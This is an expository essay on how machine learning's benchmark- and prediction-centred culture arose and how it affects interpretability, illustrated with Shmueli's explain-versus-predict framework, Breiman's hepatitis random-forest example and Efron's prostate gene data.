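# How the prediction-first culture of machine learning shaped interpretability research

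## Explaining and predicting, and how machine learning came to be judged by prediction

Machine learning is the branch of computer science in which a program gets its rules from data instead of from a programmer. A researcher picks a flexible mathematical model, fits it to a set of examples, and then scores it in a held-out test, on examples not used in the fitting. Interpretability is a younger line of research into why a trained model gives the outputs it does. Researchers ask which inputs mattered, what the components inside the model compute, and what would have to be different for the output to change. These questions are hard to answer because nobody wrote the model's rules. A training procedure automatically sets the billions of numbers in a large language model, and a researcher learns almost nothing by reading them one by one.

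Interpretability developed within machine learning, where progress means making fewer errors on unseen data. Statistics, the older discipline, has mostly used models to find out how data arise. A claim about why a model produced an output seems closer to the kind made in statistics, because it is about causes. But interpretability researchers may have kept the machine-learning habit and judged their explanations the way they would judge a predictor. Understanding what that would mean requires knowing how explaining differs from predicting and where the habit came from.

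### Explanation, prediction and description

In *To Explain or to Predict?*, the statistician Galit Shmueli (2010) defines explanatory modelling as the use of a statistical model to test a causal hypothesis. A researcher has a theory that one thing causes another, chooses measurable variables to represent both, and checks whether the data support the theory. Predictive modelling uses a model to forecast new or future observations, by whatever method forecasts best. Descriptive modelling summarises the structure of a dataset compactly, without relying on a causal theory or aiming to forecast. The same regression equation can serve all three purposes, which is a large part of why people confuse them.

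Her best illustration is a study of coin prices on eBay, in which Lucking-Reiley and colleagues used 461 auctions to examine what determines the final price. They regressed the logarithm of the price on the coin's book value, the minimum bid, whether there was a secret reserve price, the length of the auction and the seller's good and bad ratings. They left out the number of bidders, although it very likely affects the price, because bidders decide whether to join in, so their number is partly a result of the other variables. They kept statistically insignificant variables because they were part of the theory. They measured the model's fit on the same auctions they had used to estimate it. They reported their findings in causal terms, such as that a longer auction raises the price.

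People who forecast auction prices do nearly all of this differently. They include the number of bids so far, because it is known midway through an auction and helps predict the final price. They let a flexible algorithm find the relationship between the inputs and the price, often one that nobody can interpret, and they test it on auctions they held back. The two approaches serve different purposes. A seller deciding whether to run an auction for ten days needs the economists' study, while a bidder who wants to know where the price will end up needs the forecast.

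Shmueli acknowledges that social scientists mostly test causal hypotheses by running ordinary regressions on observational data. The causality comes from the theory, and the data contribute only associations. So "explanatory" in her sense describes a study's aim, whether or not the evidence is good enough to achieve it. In 2010 she also thought that science neglected prediction, the opposite of the complaint people now make about machine learning. Among 1,072 articles published in two leading information-systems journals between 1990 and 2006, she and a co-author found 52 empirical papers with predictive claims, only seven of which had done the predictive modelling or testing properly.

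She treats explanatory power and predictive accuracy as separate dimensions, so a model can have much of one and little of the other. Ptolemy's astronomy predicted well enough for navigators to keep using it long after astronomers knew it was wrong. Darwin's theory explains a great deal but provides no error rate for predictions about species that weren't used to develop it.

### When the wrong model predicts better

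The mathematics behind this is short. Suppose the true relationship between inputs x and outcome Y is some function f plus noise, and a researcher estimates it from a sample, getting an estimate f̂. The expected squared error of a prediction for a new case at x then splits into three parts:

EPE = Var(Y) + Bias² + Var(f̂(x))

Var(Y) is the noise that would remain even if we knew f exactly. Bias is the difference between the truth and the model's average estimate over many samples, and it comes from having the wrong form of model. Var(f̂(x)) measures how much the estimate varies from one sample to the next. Someone who wants to explain has to keep the bias low, because a biased model misdescribes the mechanism. For prediction, only the sum matters, so it is worth accepting a little bias in return for a bigger drop in variance.

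Take a regression in which the truth is Y = β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + ε, where ε is noise with variance σ². A researcher who fits exactly this equation has no bias, and pays for it by having to estimate two coefficients. A researcher who drops x₂ has only one coefficient to estimate, and some bias. Shmueli gives the general condition, which she credits to Wu, Harris and McAuley. Leaving out q predictors lowers the expected error when

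qσ² > β₂′X₂′(I − H₁)X₂β₂

The left side is the variance saved by not estimating q coefficients. On the right side, X₂ holds the sample values of the omitted predictors and β₂ their true coefficients. H₁ projects onto the kept predictors, so (I − H₁)X₂ is the part of the omitted predictors that the kept ones cannot reproduce. The right side as a whole is the squared bias, summed over the sample.

For example, suppose both predictors are standardised and have a correlation of 0.9, the omitted one has a true coefficient of 0.3, and the noise has a variance of 1. The kept predictor leaves 1 − 0.9² = 0.19 of the omitted one's variance unexplained, so the right side is n × 0.19 × 0.3² = 0.0171n, where n is the sample size. The left side is 1 whatever the sample size.

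| Sample size | Variance saved | Squared bias incurred | Average expected error, true model | Average expected error, smaller model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 0.855 | 1.040 | 1.037 |
| 100 | 1 | 1.71 | 1.020 | 1.027 |

The wrong model predicts better than the true one with 50 cases but worse with 100, and the switch happens between 58 and 59 cases. The differences are small, but a leaderboard would still rank the wrong model first with 50 cases.

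The smaller model has another defect that the table does not show. Because x₁ and x₂ are correlated, its coefficient on x₁ includes part of the effect of x₂ and averages β₁ + 0.9 × 0.3, or β₁ + 0.27. If x₁ is something a person could change without changing x₂, such as a dose, anyone who reads the coefficient as the effect of changing x₁ will overestimate that effect by 0.27 on average, whatever the sample size. With models fitted on 50 cases, a bigger test set would tend to give stronger evidence that the smaller model predicts better, but it would not expose this mistake.

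According to Shmueli, leaving variables out of a model helps prediction when the data are noisy, when the omitted coefficients are small, when predictors are strongly correlated, and when the sample is small or the omitted variables barely vary. This variance argument seems to have little bearing on models fitted to billions of examples, since in this set-up the true model predicts better once data are plentiful. Even then, explaining and predicting remain different tasks. The number of bids so far would help forecast a coin's price in a sample of any size, but it would not help a seller decide how long to run the auction.

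### Some vocabulary for causal claims

The standard terms are easiest to learn from an example. A woman suspects that afternoon coffee makes her sleep less. A year of her diary shows that she slept forty minutes less on average after an afternoon coffee than on other nights. If she only wants to predict her sleep, this record is enough, and she can expect a shorter night after an afternoon coffee.

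To find out what the coffee does, she first has to define her *estimand*, the quantity she is trying to measure. It might be the average difference, over this year's working days, between the minutes she sleeps after a coffee at three o'clock and the minutes she would have slept that same night without it. She needs to define this before choosing a method because "the effect of coffee" could also mean the effect of giving it up for good, which is a different number. She can never observe both amounts of sleep for the same night, so she has to estimate the difference indirectly.

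The diary alone can't show whether coffee makes her sleep less. Before a deadline she drinks more coffee and also lies awake worrying, so more coffee would go with less sleep even if coffee had no effect. This is *confounding*, in which a common cause produces an association that looks like an effect. One way around it is an *intervention*, meaning that she sets the variable herself instead of observing whatever value it happens to take. She could toss a coin at noon and drink coffee on heads and decaf on tails, so that deadlines don't influence which one she drinks.

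*Identification* is the argument that the evidence, together with stated assumptions, fixes a single answer. The coin supplies one such argument. The diary might supply another if she also noted her deadlines, if nothing else affects both coffee and sleep, and if she sometimes skipped coffee on deadline days and sometimes drank it on ordinary days. She could then compare her sleep with and without coffee among deadline days, and again among ordinary days. But if she drank coffee on every deadline day and on no other, coffee and deadlines would explain the diary equally well. Ten more years of the same diary would not separate the two explanations, because more data makes an estimate more precise but does not help when the data cannot determine the quantity being estimated.

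A *null model* is a comparison case known to lack the structure somebody claims to have found. Here she could shuffle the coffee entries at random among the dates, which destroys any real link with sleep, then recalculate the gap, and repeat this a thousand times. If shuffled diaries often give a gap of forty minutes, her own gap is little evidence of a link. If they almost never do, chance is an unlikely explanation, but the deadlines could still explain the gap, because shuffling does not protect against confounding.

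A held-out test doesn't detect confounding either. Suppose she builds a forecast from the January to September diary entries and tests it on October to December. It will do well, because she still drinks coffee before deadlines. The forecast fails only when she acts on it by switching to decaf, because the deadline still keeps her awake.

### How prediction became the proof of progress

Machine learning came to judge systems by their scores on unseen data for reasons that had a lot to do with money and trust, although nothing in the idea of a learning machine requires this standard. Much of this history comes from one source, the linguist Mark Liberman. His lecture slides, Liberman (2015), *Why Human Language Technology (almost) works*, trace it back to John Pierce, an executive at Bell Labs, the research arm of the American telephone company. Pierce was influential because he had supervised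 the team that built the first transistor and overseen the first communications satellite.

In 1966 Pierce chaired a committee that reported to the US National Academy of Sciences on machine translation. The committee found that the translations were not very good and advised spending money "hardheadedly" on realistic, short-range goals. It also thought that the science of language should come before the engineering. Funders inferred a harsher judgment than the committee had stated, and American support for machine translation fell to nothing for more than twenty years.

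Three years later Pierce wrote a letter to an acoustics journal about speech recognition, this time speaking only for himself, and he was not polite. People in the field behaved "like mad inventors or untrustworthy engineers". They built elaborate systems that flopped in obscure ways, and nobody learned anything: "The work has been an experience, not an experiment." He also wrote that to sell suckers, "one uses deceit and offers glamor". (Later retellings sometimes attach that phrase to machine translation. In the passages that Liberman quotes, it belongs to the speech letter.)

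From 1972 to 1975, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's research funder, tried classical artificial intelligence on speech. It regarded the result as a failure and stopped. According to Liberman, there was no US research funding for speech recognition or machine translation from 1975 to 1986.

Charles Wayne, on loan to DARPA from the National Security Agency, got the funding restarted. His design answered Pierce's criticisms almost point by point. To guard against glamour and deceit, he chose a well-defined measure of success and had a neutral agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, apply it to data that every team shared. To make sure that people learned something from the work, he required the teams to reveal their methods to the sponsor and to each other when the results came out. The organisers published a detailed definition of the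 task, the scoring software, and data for training and trial runs at the start, but withheld the final test data. Liberman calls this arrangement the common task method.

The disclosure rule usually gets too little attention. Pierce had complained that the work yielded no "simple, clear, sure knowledge". Wayne's programme offered a score and an exchange of methods instead, and the score is much easier to copy.

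Many sceptics of Pierce's school objected that no amount of measuring turns water into gasoline, and many researchers complained that the plan was like being back in first grade, told exactly what to do and then tested repeatedly. The plan still worked, and Liberman gives a persuasive explanation. Funders could see progress, so they kept funding the work. Scoring was automatic and the code was public, so the researchers who had objected to two tests a year were soon testing themselves every hour. The shared data and results also created a community that even groups without grants joined. Liberman adds that when every program has to interpret the same ambiguous evidence, guessing well becomes a kind of gambling game. Statistical methods are good at such games but need more data, which makes sharing even more valuable.

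Liberman's comparison of two conferences shows how completely the field adopted the rule. At a 1983 meeting on applied language processing, none of the 34 presentations used a published dataset or a formal measure. At the main computational linguistics conference of 2010, all 274 used published data and published evaluation methods. Machine learning itself made a similar change at about the same time. It had been a small community with its own workshop since 1981. According to the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), by Moritz Hardt and Benjamin Recht, its members saw in the late 1980s that they needed a stricter way to measure progress on concrete tasks. David Aha, a graduate student, put a collection of datasets online at Irvine, and datasets became the field's benchmarks.

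Others had the idea before Wayne. Bill Highleyman set out many of the principles in a 1959 dissertation on reading handwritten characters, and mailed his data to other researchers (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025, *The Benchmarking Epistemology*). Researchers in information retrieval, the study of document search, had been running shared tests since the 1960s. DARPA added the authority and money to make the practice compulsory.

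The statistician David Donoho makes the strongest claim for the common task method in *50 Years of Data Science* (2017). He writes that the fields where machine learning has succeeded are essentially those that have applied this method systematically. A common task has a public training dataset, enrolled competitors, and a referee who automatically scores each entry on data the competitors cannot see. Donoho was answering Leo Breiman, who in 2001 had divided statisticians into those who model how data arise and those who only want to predict. Donoho thought Breiman was right to praise the predictive culture but had missed its "secret sauce", which was the combination of that culture with the common task.

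That may well be true, but it is an association, because fields were not assigned to the method at random. Some problems have answers that are easy to obtain and undisputed, such as a transcript for a recording or a label for a photograph. It is easy to organise a competition on these problems, and learning algorithms also have the best chance of solving them, so the kind of problem could account for both the competitions and the success. Liberman lists faster computers, more digital text and better algorithms as reasons why language technology came to work, and says only that the change of culture is "probably" more important. It seems beyond serious doubt that the method helped, since there would have been no funding without it, but how much of the success it explains is much less clear.

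### What a score can support

Part of the appeal of a held-out score is how little one has to assume in order to use it. Freiesleben and Zezulka spell this out. For a model f and an evaluation set of n examples, the score is the average loss

R̂(f) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

where ℓ measures how far the model's prediction for example i lies from the right answer yᵢ. The quantity of interest is the expected error R(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)], the average loss over the whole population that the examples come from. The score is a good estimate of it if the evaluation data had no influence on the model, if the examples are independent draws from one fixed distribution, and if there are enough of them. Nobody needs a theory of how the model works, or of how the world does.

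It also means that the score only supports conclusions about performance on more data of the same sort. To draw a broader conclusion, such as that image recognition in general is improving, a researcher needs additional assumptions and evidence for them. Freiesleben and Zezulka write this as M(F) ∧ A → I, where measurements M(F) of a set of models F, together with assumptions A, yield the inference I. Their second example is a contest to predict how the lives of children from fragile families would turn out, in which every entry did poorly. To conclude from this that lives are unpredictable, a researcher would have to rule out more mundane explanations, such as too few families or the wrong questions in the survey.

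In practice, researchers have broken even the few rules there are. Statisticians said to keep the test set locked away, but machine learning researchers put it on the internet, and model builders have scored themselves against it repeatedly, which should have made the results worthless. In *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, an essay from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, Moritz Hardt accepts nearly every criticism of benchmarks but points out that model rankings carry over surprisingly well from one dataset to another, even though accuracy figures don't carry over even between similar datasets. To test this, researchers built ImageNot, a dataset of noisy web material that matched the ImageNet photograph collection in size but was otherwise as different as they could make it. When they trained the main model designs of the ImageNet era on it from scratch,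 the models ranked in the same order as they had on ImageNet.

This is the best evidence that the competitions measured something real. Hardt does not think it extends safely to language models. Developers train these models on much of the internet, so a weaker model may score well because its training data prepared it for the test. When a benchmark averages many tasks, adding a few poor models can also change the order of the leaders. The result also concerns only predictors, whose outputs can be checked against known answers. This limit matters for interpretability because there is usually no known answer for why a model did what it did.

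### What critics said it cost

One of the first thorough critics, Karen Sparck Jones, came from inside the evaluation community. She was a Cambridge computer scientist who had helped to found the study of document search. In Sparck Jones (2001), *Automatic language and information processing*, she reviewed six tasks that DARPA had sponsored or influenced. She did not dispute that the tests had improved the technology, especially speech recognition, but she objected that they measured systems without their users.

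Sparck Jones imagines someone looking for material on modern laser printing. One search engine lists a document about lasers, with a paragraph on printing, in fifth place, and a document about printing, with a very similar paragraph on lasers, in tenth. Another engine lists them the other way round. Both engines get the same score, but a reader who reaches the tenth result has already read the fifth, and what the reader still needs to know depends on which document that was. Speech recognition has a similar problem. The usual measure counts wrong words, but a program that searches recordings normally ignores word order and small function words, so many of the counted errors don't affect the search. Sparck Jones described an ever tighter "vicious evaluation circle", in which teams pursued percentage gains on a measure and nobody checked whether it was connected with anyone's needs.

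Kenneth Church helped lead the return to data in the 1990s, when few papers in computational linguistics had an evaluation section. In Church and Hestness (2019), *A survey of 25 years of evaluation*, he still prefers numbers to the earlier system, in which reviewers gave high marks to papers from their own school and the most senior opinion won. But he repeats his 2017 complaint that the literature was becoming "a giant leaderboard, where publication depends on numbers and little else". He named insight and explanation among the things that had dropped out. He thought people had even begun to treat it as an advantage that machine learning was too powerful and too opaque for anyone to need to discuss how it worked.

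Church and Hestness also show that scores can understate or overstate how good a system is. One image-labelling benchmark accepts only one label for each object, so only one of "baseball cap", "cap", "green hat" and "hat" counts as correct, and systems are better than their scores suggest. In other cases systems are worse than their scores suggest. Jack Godfrey, who had long experience with speech data, noticed a large gap between results in academic contests and results on the tasks that sponsors cared about. Psychologists would ask whether any such test gives consistent results and measures what it is meant to measure. Church and Hestness doubt that many of the field's measures would meet these standards.

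Scoring itself may not be at fault. Church and Kordoni (2022), in *Emerging Trends*, recall that IBM's Watson beat the two best human players of the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, and that hardly anyone remembers how it won, though everyone remembers that it did. They contrast this with a document-search evaluation whose organisers sorted the entries by type of method and reported that neural language models beat other neural networks, which beat traditional techniques. That evaluation used a shared test and shared data, and it taught people more than who won. Church and Kordoni identify weak leadership and poor peer review as the root causes. If they are right, researchers could keep their benchmarks and still ask for explanations.

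Drawing on interviews, archives and computational analysis of the research record, the sociologists Bernard Koch and David Peterson argue in *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (2024) that artificial intelligence researchers before the late 1980s judged work as most scientists do, through slow argument among peers who weighed many virtues at once. Benchmarking let researchers set aside their unresolved disputes and attend only to predictive accuracy on applied tasks. In Koch and Peterson's account, explainability lost its place as a criterion, along with theoretical consistency, parsimony and efficiency. They credit the change with much of the field's most dramatic progress, which came afterward, but argue that it also made research less varied. In a passage highlighted by the review *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025), they write that where only record accuracy earns prestige,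 "the safest research choice becomes incrementally advancing proven methods, not innovating new ones".

This criticism is the most relevant to the history of interpretability, but it is an interpretation. Liberman's conference counts show that evaluation became universal, but they do not show that insight declined, which nobody seems to have measured. People on several sides of the field have made similar complaints for over two decades, and still do. In May 2026, *Position: Ideas Should be the Center of Machine Learning Research* (2026) argued that the unit of scientific value should be the idea and not a marginal gain on a leaderboard.

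### How far the sciences have followed

The preference for prediction has spread well beyond computer science. Méndez Isla, Larivière and Kozlowski (2026), in *From inference to prediction*, searched the titles and abstracts of papers from 1990 to 2025 for 255 techniques, and found 4.9 million papers that named at least one. They classified the techniques by purpose, with linear and logistic regression, whose coefficients a person can read, as tools for inference, and neural networks and large ensembles of models as tools for prediction.

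Since about 2015, deep learning has grown faster than the scientific literature as a whole in all four broad domains studied. The share of linear and logistic regression in the collection has fallen since 2016. In the health and social sciences, where readers used to expect a model they could interpret, use of these methods now grows more slowly than the disciplines themselves. After 2022, the fastest growth was in papers on large language models such as ChatGPT, in which the scientist often controls only the prompt.

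The shift looks real, but its size is uncertain. Over the whole period, logistic regression is still the most common technique in the collection, at 11 per cent, ahead of deep learning at 4 per cent. In the social sciences, regression roughly holds its share in the paper's comparison of the years before and after 2015, but drops sharply in its year-by-year curves. The labels also depend on the technique, regardless of why scientists used it. A hospital analyst who fits a logistic regression only to forecast which patients will be readmitted is counted under inference, while a biologist who trains a neural network to find out which genes to knock out next is counted under prediction.

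## Breiman's hepatitis data: accuracy first, then ask why

Leo Breiman was an academic probabilist for seven years, then resigned and spent thirteen years as a freelance consultant. His clients wanted predictions, such as the next day's ozone level in Los Angeles or the class of a submarine from its sonar returns. He came to believe that a model should be judged by how well it predicts new cases. In 1980 he joined the statistics department at Berkeley and began to read the journals, where almost every article began with the assumption that some particular process had generated the data.

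Breiman (2001), in *Statistical Modeling*, made this contrast into a theory of two cultures. Both treat nature as a black box that turns variables x into responses y. Statisticians in the data modelling culture assume a random process inside the box, such as a linear equation plus noise, then estimate its coefficients and check the fit with yes-or-no tests. Those in the algorithmic modelling culture treat the inside as unknown, look for any function f(x) that predicts y, and judge it by its accuracy on new cases. Breiman put 98% of statisticians in the first culture and 2% in the second, without giving a source. The Stanford statistician Bradley Efron replied that the second group was a lot bigger, at least around Stanford.

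Breiman argued that conclusions drawn from a fitted model describe the model's mechanism, and describe nature's mechanism only if the two are alike. He recalled a study of sex discrimination in which a statistician regressed the salaries of a university's faculty on gender and measures of academic performance. The coefficient on gender was significant at the 5% level, and people took this as strong evidence of discrimination without asking whether the data could answer the question. Tests of fit gave little protection against using the wrong model. When Breiman simulated data with seven input variables and a controlled amount of curvature, the standard tests did not reject a linear model until the curvature was extreme.

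His remedy was to "go for predictive accuracy first, then try to understand why". This is already a programme for interpretability research, in which a researcher trains the most accurate black box available and then extracts information from it. It requires two inferences, which Breiman did not separate. The first is from a measurement of the black box to a claim about how it works, and the second is from how it works to a claim about nature. The second can fail because a forest of decision trees could depend heavily on a variable that has no effect on anything in the world.

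### The hepatitis patients

Breiman's main example was a set of 155 hepatitis patients, with 19 measurements on each. Of these, 32 died and 123 survived, so predicting that everyone would live gives an error rate of 20.6%. He first fitted a logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of the measurements into a probability of death. To estimate its error rate, he held back a random tenth of the patients, fitted the model on the rest, and counted the errors on the held-back tenth. The average error rate over 100 repetitions was 17.4%.

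To see which variables mattered, Breiman divided each coefficient by its standard deviation, as analysts usually do. Variables 7 and 11 ranked highest. But a logistic regression on those two alone had an error rate of 22.9%, which is higher than the error rate from predicting that every patient survives.

He then tried a random forest, a large collection of decision trees that vote on each case. The algorithm grows each tree on its own bootstrap sample, drawn at random with replacement from the patients, so each tree's sample leaves out some patients. At each branching, it considers only a random selection of the variables, which makes the trees differ more. The forest's error rate was 12.3%.

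A coefficient table is no use here, because a forest has no coefficients. Breiman's substitute is now known as permutation importance. For each tree, he took the patients left out of its bootstrap sample and shuffled one variable's values among them, so that each patient had somebody else's value for that variable and their own values for the rest. He ran the altered patients down the tree and recorded its predictions. Once the whole forest had grown, he calculated how much the shuffling had raised the error rate. Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, write the general version for variable j as

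VIⱼ = Σ [ L(yᵢ, f(xᵢ^π,ʲ)) − L(yᵢ, f(xᵢ)) ]

where L is the loss, xᵢ is the data for case i, and xᵢ^π,ʲ is the same data with a shuffled value in place of variable j. The model f stays as it was, and nobody refits it. That makes the method cheap, and it works on any model at all.

The variables that stood out in the forest were 12 and 17. As a check, Breiman ran models on each of them alone.

| Model | Variables used | Error rate |
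|---|---|---|
| Predict that everyone survives | none | 20.6% |
| Logistic regression | all 19 | 17.4% |
| Logistic regression | 7 and 11 | 22.9% |
| Logistic regression | 12 | 15.7% |
| Logistic regression | 17 | 19.3% |
| Random forest | all 19 | 12.3% |
| Random forest | 12 | 14.3% |
| Random forest | 17 | 14.3% |

A forest using variables 12 and 17 together did no better than one using either alone, and the two were highly correlated. Breiman thought this explained an earlier result. Peter Gregory of Stanford's medical school had picked out variables 6, 12, 14 and 19 as important. Persi Diaconis and Efron ran a similar selection on 500 bootstrap samples, found that none of the four was selected in more than 60% of the samples, and warned against taking the list too seriously. According to Breiman, variables 12 and 17 can substitute for each other, so a procedure that picks one gains little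 from adding the other, and neither gets picked often.

From this and two other examples he concluded that higher predictive accuracy "is associated with more reliable information about the underlying data mechanism".

### What the example supports

Half of that conclusion is sound. A model that predicts badly is a poor guide to which variables matter, and testing on held-out patients is a good way to detect such a model. The logistic regression was hardly better than predicting that everyone survives, and an analyst who skipped that test would not have known, because the standardised coefficients would have looked just as authoritative.

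These numbers give less support to the other half of the claim, that better prediction brings better information about the mechanism. In a group of 155 patients, the error rates come to about 27 mistakes for logistic regression and 19 for the forest, and Breiman reports no margin of error for either. Some of the difference also has little to do with the two cultures. A logistic regression on variable 12 alone beat the one on all 19 variables, which can happen because estimating many coefficients from few cases adds variance, as Shmueli's derivation shows. The single-variable model closes a third of the gap between the full logistic regression and the forest, and it still belongs to the data modelling culture.

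He also concluded that variable 12 or 17 alone provides virtually all of the predictive capability. That seems too strong, since going from 20.6% to 14.3% is about three quarters of the full forest's improvement.

A bigger problem is that nobody knew the true mechanism, so Breiman could only check the forest's explanation with more predictions. Running the model on one variable alone shows that the variable carries information about who will die, but a proxy for the real cause would carry such information too. Suppose y depends only on x₁, and x₂ has no effect on y but has a correlation of 0.9 with x₁. A model given only x₂ will still account for 0.9² = 81% of the variation that x₁ produces.

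The paper identifies variables 12 and 17 only by number, without saying what they measure. A doctor would need to know this to choose a treatment, even though it isn't needed for prediction. For example, one variable could record fluid in the abdomen and the other a protein that a failing liver stops making. Both would predict death very well, but draining the fluid would not repair the liver.

In a comment printed with Breiman's paper, Efron questioned the importance scores. By his count, variable 12 or 17 had appeared in 60% of the bootstrap selections, while variable 19, which was not one of the two that the forest singled out, had appeared in 59% by itself. He asked in what sense any of these variables is "important" or "not important". Breiman admitted that the question had puzzled him on and off for quite a while. "My definition of variable importance is based on prediction," he wrote.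 He added that importance had no satisfactory theoretical definition yet, which left his score without an estimand.

### Many good models, many explanations

Breiman supplied one of the best arguments against inferring a mechanism from an accurate model. Many different models often have about the same, lowest error. He called this the Rashomon effect, after the Japanese film in which four witnesses agree on the facts but tell very different stories about what happened. With 30 variables, there are about 140,000 ways to choose five for a linear regression, and usually many of the equations fit within 1% of the best. Breiman illustrated this with three such equations. Only one variable appears in more than one of them, so the variables that seem to matter depend on which equation is chosen.

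He meant this as a criticism of data modellers, who fit one equation and believe it. But his own evidence shows that algorithmic models have the same problem. He once trained a small neural network 100 times on simple three-dimensional data, changing only the random starting weights. The runs ended in 32 distinct solutions with about equal test error, and each related the inputs to the output differently. Removing a random 2% or 3% of the training data could also produce quite a different decision tree with almost the same accuracy. Accuracy therefore gives no basis for choosing between the explanations these models provide.

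Breiman's suggested fix was to average over many competing models, as a random forest does. Averaging makes the answer more stable, so two analysts with slightly different data are more likely to agree. It does not make the answer more causal, because trees grown on the same patients will all pick up the same confounding.

Bruce Hoadley, who built credit scores at the company Fair, Isaac, raised a related difficulty in his comment on Breiman's paper. He had noticed that his team could generally match a rival's accuracy if it was free to construct new input variables, and he jokingly called this the Ping-Pong theorem. If x₁ is important in one black box, the theorem implies that there is another, equally accurate, that doesn't use x₁ as an input and where x₁ therefore has no importance. Hoadley liked permutation importance but doubted that importance could really be measured. His theorem was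 an unproven generalisation from experience, but it suggests that an importance score belongs to a particular model with a particular set of inputs.

### Shuffling correlated variables

Permutation importance has a further weakness when variables are correlated, as 12 and 17 were. Several researchers had noticed from 2007 onwards that it tends to exaggerate the importance of such variables. Hooker and Mentch explained why in a paper later revised, with Zhou as a third author, as *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation*. Shuffling one variable alone creates combinations that hardly ever occur. In their example, shuffling pregnancy status in a model that also includes gender creates records of pregnant men. The training data contained none, so the model's predictions for them depend on how that kind of model happens to extrapolate.

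They tested this on simulated data in which the outcome depended linearly on ten variables with known coefficients. The first five variables had a coefficient of 1, the sixth had 0, and the others had 0.5, 0.8, 1.2 and 1.5. When all ten were independent, permutation importance ranked them correctly for random forests, neural networks and linear regression. The researchers then gave x₁ and x₂ a correlation of 0.9 and changed nothing else. In the forests and neural networks, both variables now ranked above x₃, x₄ and x₅, which had the same coefficient, and often above x₉, which had a larger one. Linear regression still ranked the variables correctly, because a linear model extrapolates correctly when the true relationship is linear.

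A smaller simulation shows how an irrelevant variable can appear important in a forest. The outcome depended only on x₁, but x₂ had a correlation of 0.9 with x₁. The data lay along a diagonal, from low values of both variables to high values of both, and shuffling one variable moved many points into the two empty corners. A tree predicts by averaging the training cases that share a branch with the new point. In an empty corner, those cases may come from either end of the diagonal, so shuffling x₂ can change the prediction a great deal even though x₂ has no effect on the outcome.

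Other measures of importance do not all measure the same thing. Hooker and Mentch's formulas show how much they differ for a linear model. Suppose y = x₁ + x₂ + noise, where both variables have a variance of 1 and their correlation is 0.9. Shuffling x₁ freely raises the average squared error by 2. Shuffling it only among cases with the same value of x₂, which avoids creating combinations not found in the data, raises the error by 0.38. Dropping x₁ and refitting the model raises it by 0.19, because x₂ contains most of the same information. Dropping both variables raises it by 3.8. These numbers are all correct, but they answer different questions, and "how important is x₁?" could refer to more than one of them.

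The choice matters with real data too. Hooker and Mentch used a random forest to predict hourly bicycle rentals from 14 variables. Temperature ranked high in importance when they shuffled it in the trained model, but quite low when they shuffled it and retrained the model, presumably because other variables carry much of the same information.

Whether the extrapolation is a fault depends on what one wants to explain. Shuffling an input is an intervention on the model, and the model does give those outputs for pregnant men, so the result is informative to someone who wants to know what the function f computes everywhere. Breiman wanted to know about patients, and for that purpose the model's behaviour on patients who could not exist is noise.

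### Near-perfect prediction with replaceable genes

Nearly twenty years after his comment, Efron returned to the argument with an example of his own in *Prediction, Estimation, and Attribution* (Efron, 2020). He conceded that Breiman had been "more prescient than me" about the rise of prediction algorithms, then examined whether those algorithms could do attribution, his term for assigning significance to individual predictors.

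Efron's data came from 102 men, 52 with prostate cancer and 50 without, and included the activity of 6,033 genes in each man. He trained a random forest on a random half of the men and tested it on the other half. It classified 50 of those 51 men correctly. The software also gave every gene an importance score. This score added up how much each gene had improved the splits in the trees, so it was not the permutation score. It was positive for 348 genes and highest for gene 1031.

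Efron removed gene 1031 and trained a new forest, which made no errors on the test set. He then removed the top five genes, the top ten and so on up to the top 160, and the new forests never made more than three errors. When he removed all 348 genes that the original forest had used, the new forest again made no errors. It had its own list of 364 "important" genes. He removed those as well, and a forest trained on the remaining 5,321 genes made one error.

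This is very close to Hoadley's Ping-Pong theorem, carried out on real data. It shows that a nearly perfect test score gave little reason to single out the genes the forest happened to use. Gene 1031 may still be related to cancer, since many other genes can rise and fall with one that matters. Breiman had read the importance scores as scientifically interesting information in his third example, a forest trained on 4,682 genes from 81 lymphoma samples.

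Efron also gives a theoretical reason to expect this. Suppose that N₀ genes have no connection with a disease and N₁ genes have a weak one, all of the same strength. As N₀ grows, accurate prediction remains possible if N₁ grows in proportion to √N₀, but effective attribution requires N₁ to grow in proportion to N₀. If the number of irrelevant genes rises a hundredfold, prediction needs only ten times as many relevant ones, while attribution needs a hundred times as many. Prediction needs fewer because a model can combine weak evidence from many genes without determining whether each one is connected with the disease, as attribution requires.

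A poor estimate can also predict nearly as well as a good one. Efron takes 25 draws from a bell curve of unknown centre and estimates the centre by their mean or by their median. The median's squared error is 57% larger than the mean's for estimating the centre, but only 2% larger for predicting the next draw, because most of the prediction error comes from the randomness of that draw. Held-out error is therefore a crude way to tell a good estimate from a bad one.

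The lasso, a form of regression that keeps only a few variables, gave the result that is hardest to reconcile with Breiman's inference. On the same split of the prostate data, it made 13 errors, while the forest had made one. Yet when Efron applied the lasso to all 102 men, the 29 genes it ranked highest differed sharply in activity between patients and controls, and he thought it usefully indicated which genes were important. It seems to have been a better guide to the important genes than the forest, despite predicting much worse. This is only one dataset, and the true list of genes is unknown here too, so Efron could only compare the lasso's choices with gene-by-gene tests.

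Efron then trained the forest on the men with the lowest identification numbers and tested it on those with the highest, instead of dividing them at random. Its errors rose from one to twelve, an error rate of 24%. Efron suspects that the men were enrolled in roughly that order and that the study's methods changed slightly over time. A random split mixes early and late patients, so it is guaranteed to hide such a drift. He wrote that he would worry about recommending the forest's rule to a friend concerned about prostate cancer.

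### Predicting under which conditions?

David Cox, the Oxford statistician who invented one of the data models Breiman thought people overused, had raised this issue in 2001. He accepted that a black box may be best when new cases closely resemble old ones, as in flood forecasting. But people often want predictions under quite different conditions. Cox asked what would happen to the yearly number of cancers in the United States if doctors cut their use of X-rays by 10%. This is a question about an intervention, and testing a model on a held-out sample of today's patients cannot settle it. He wanted models that were "potentially causal", and did not think that fit, or predictive success, should be the main basis for choosing one.

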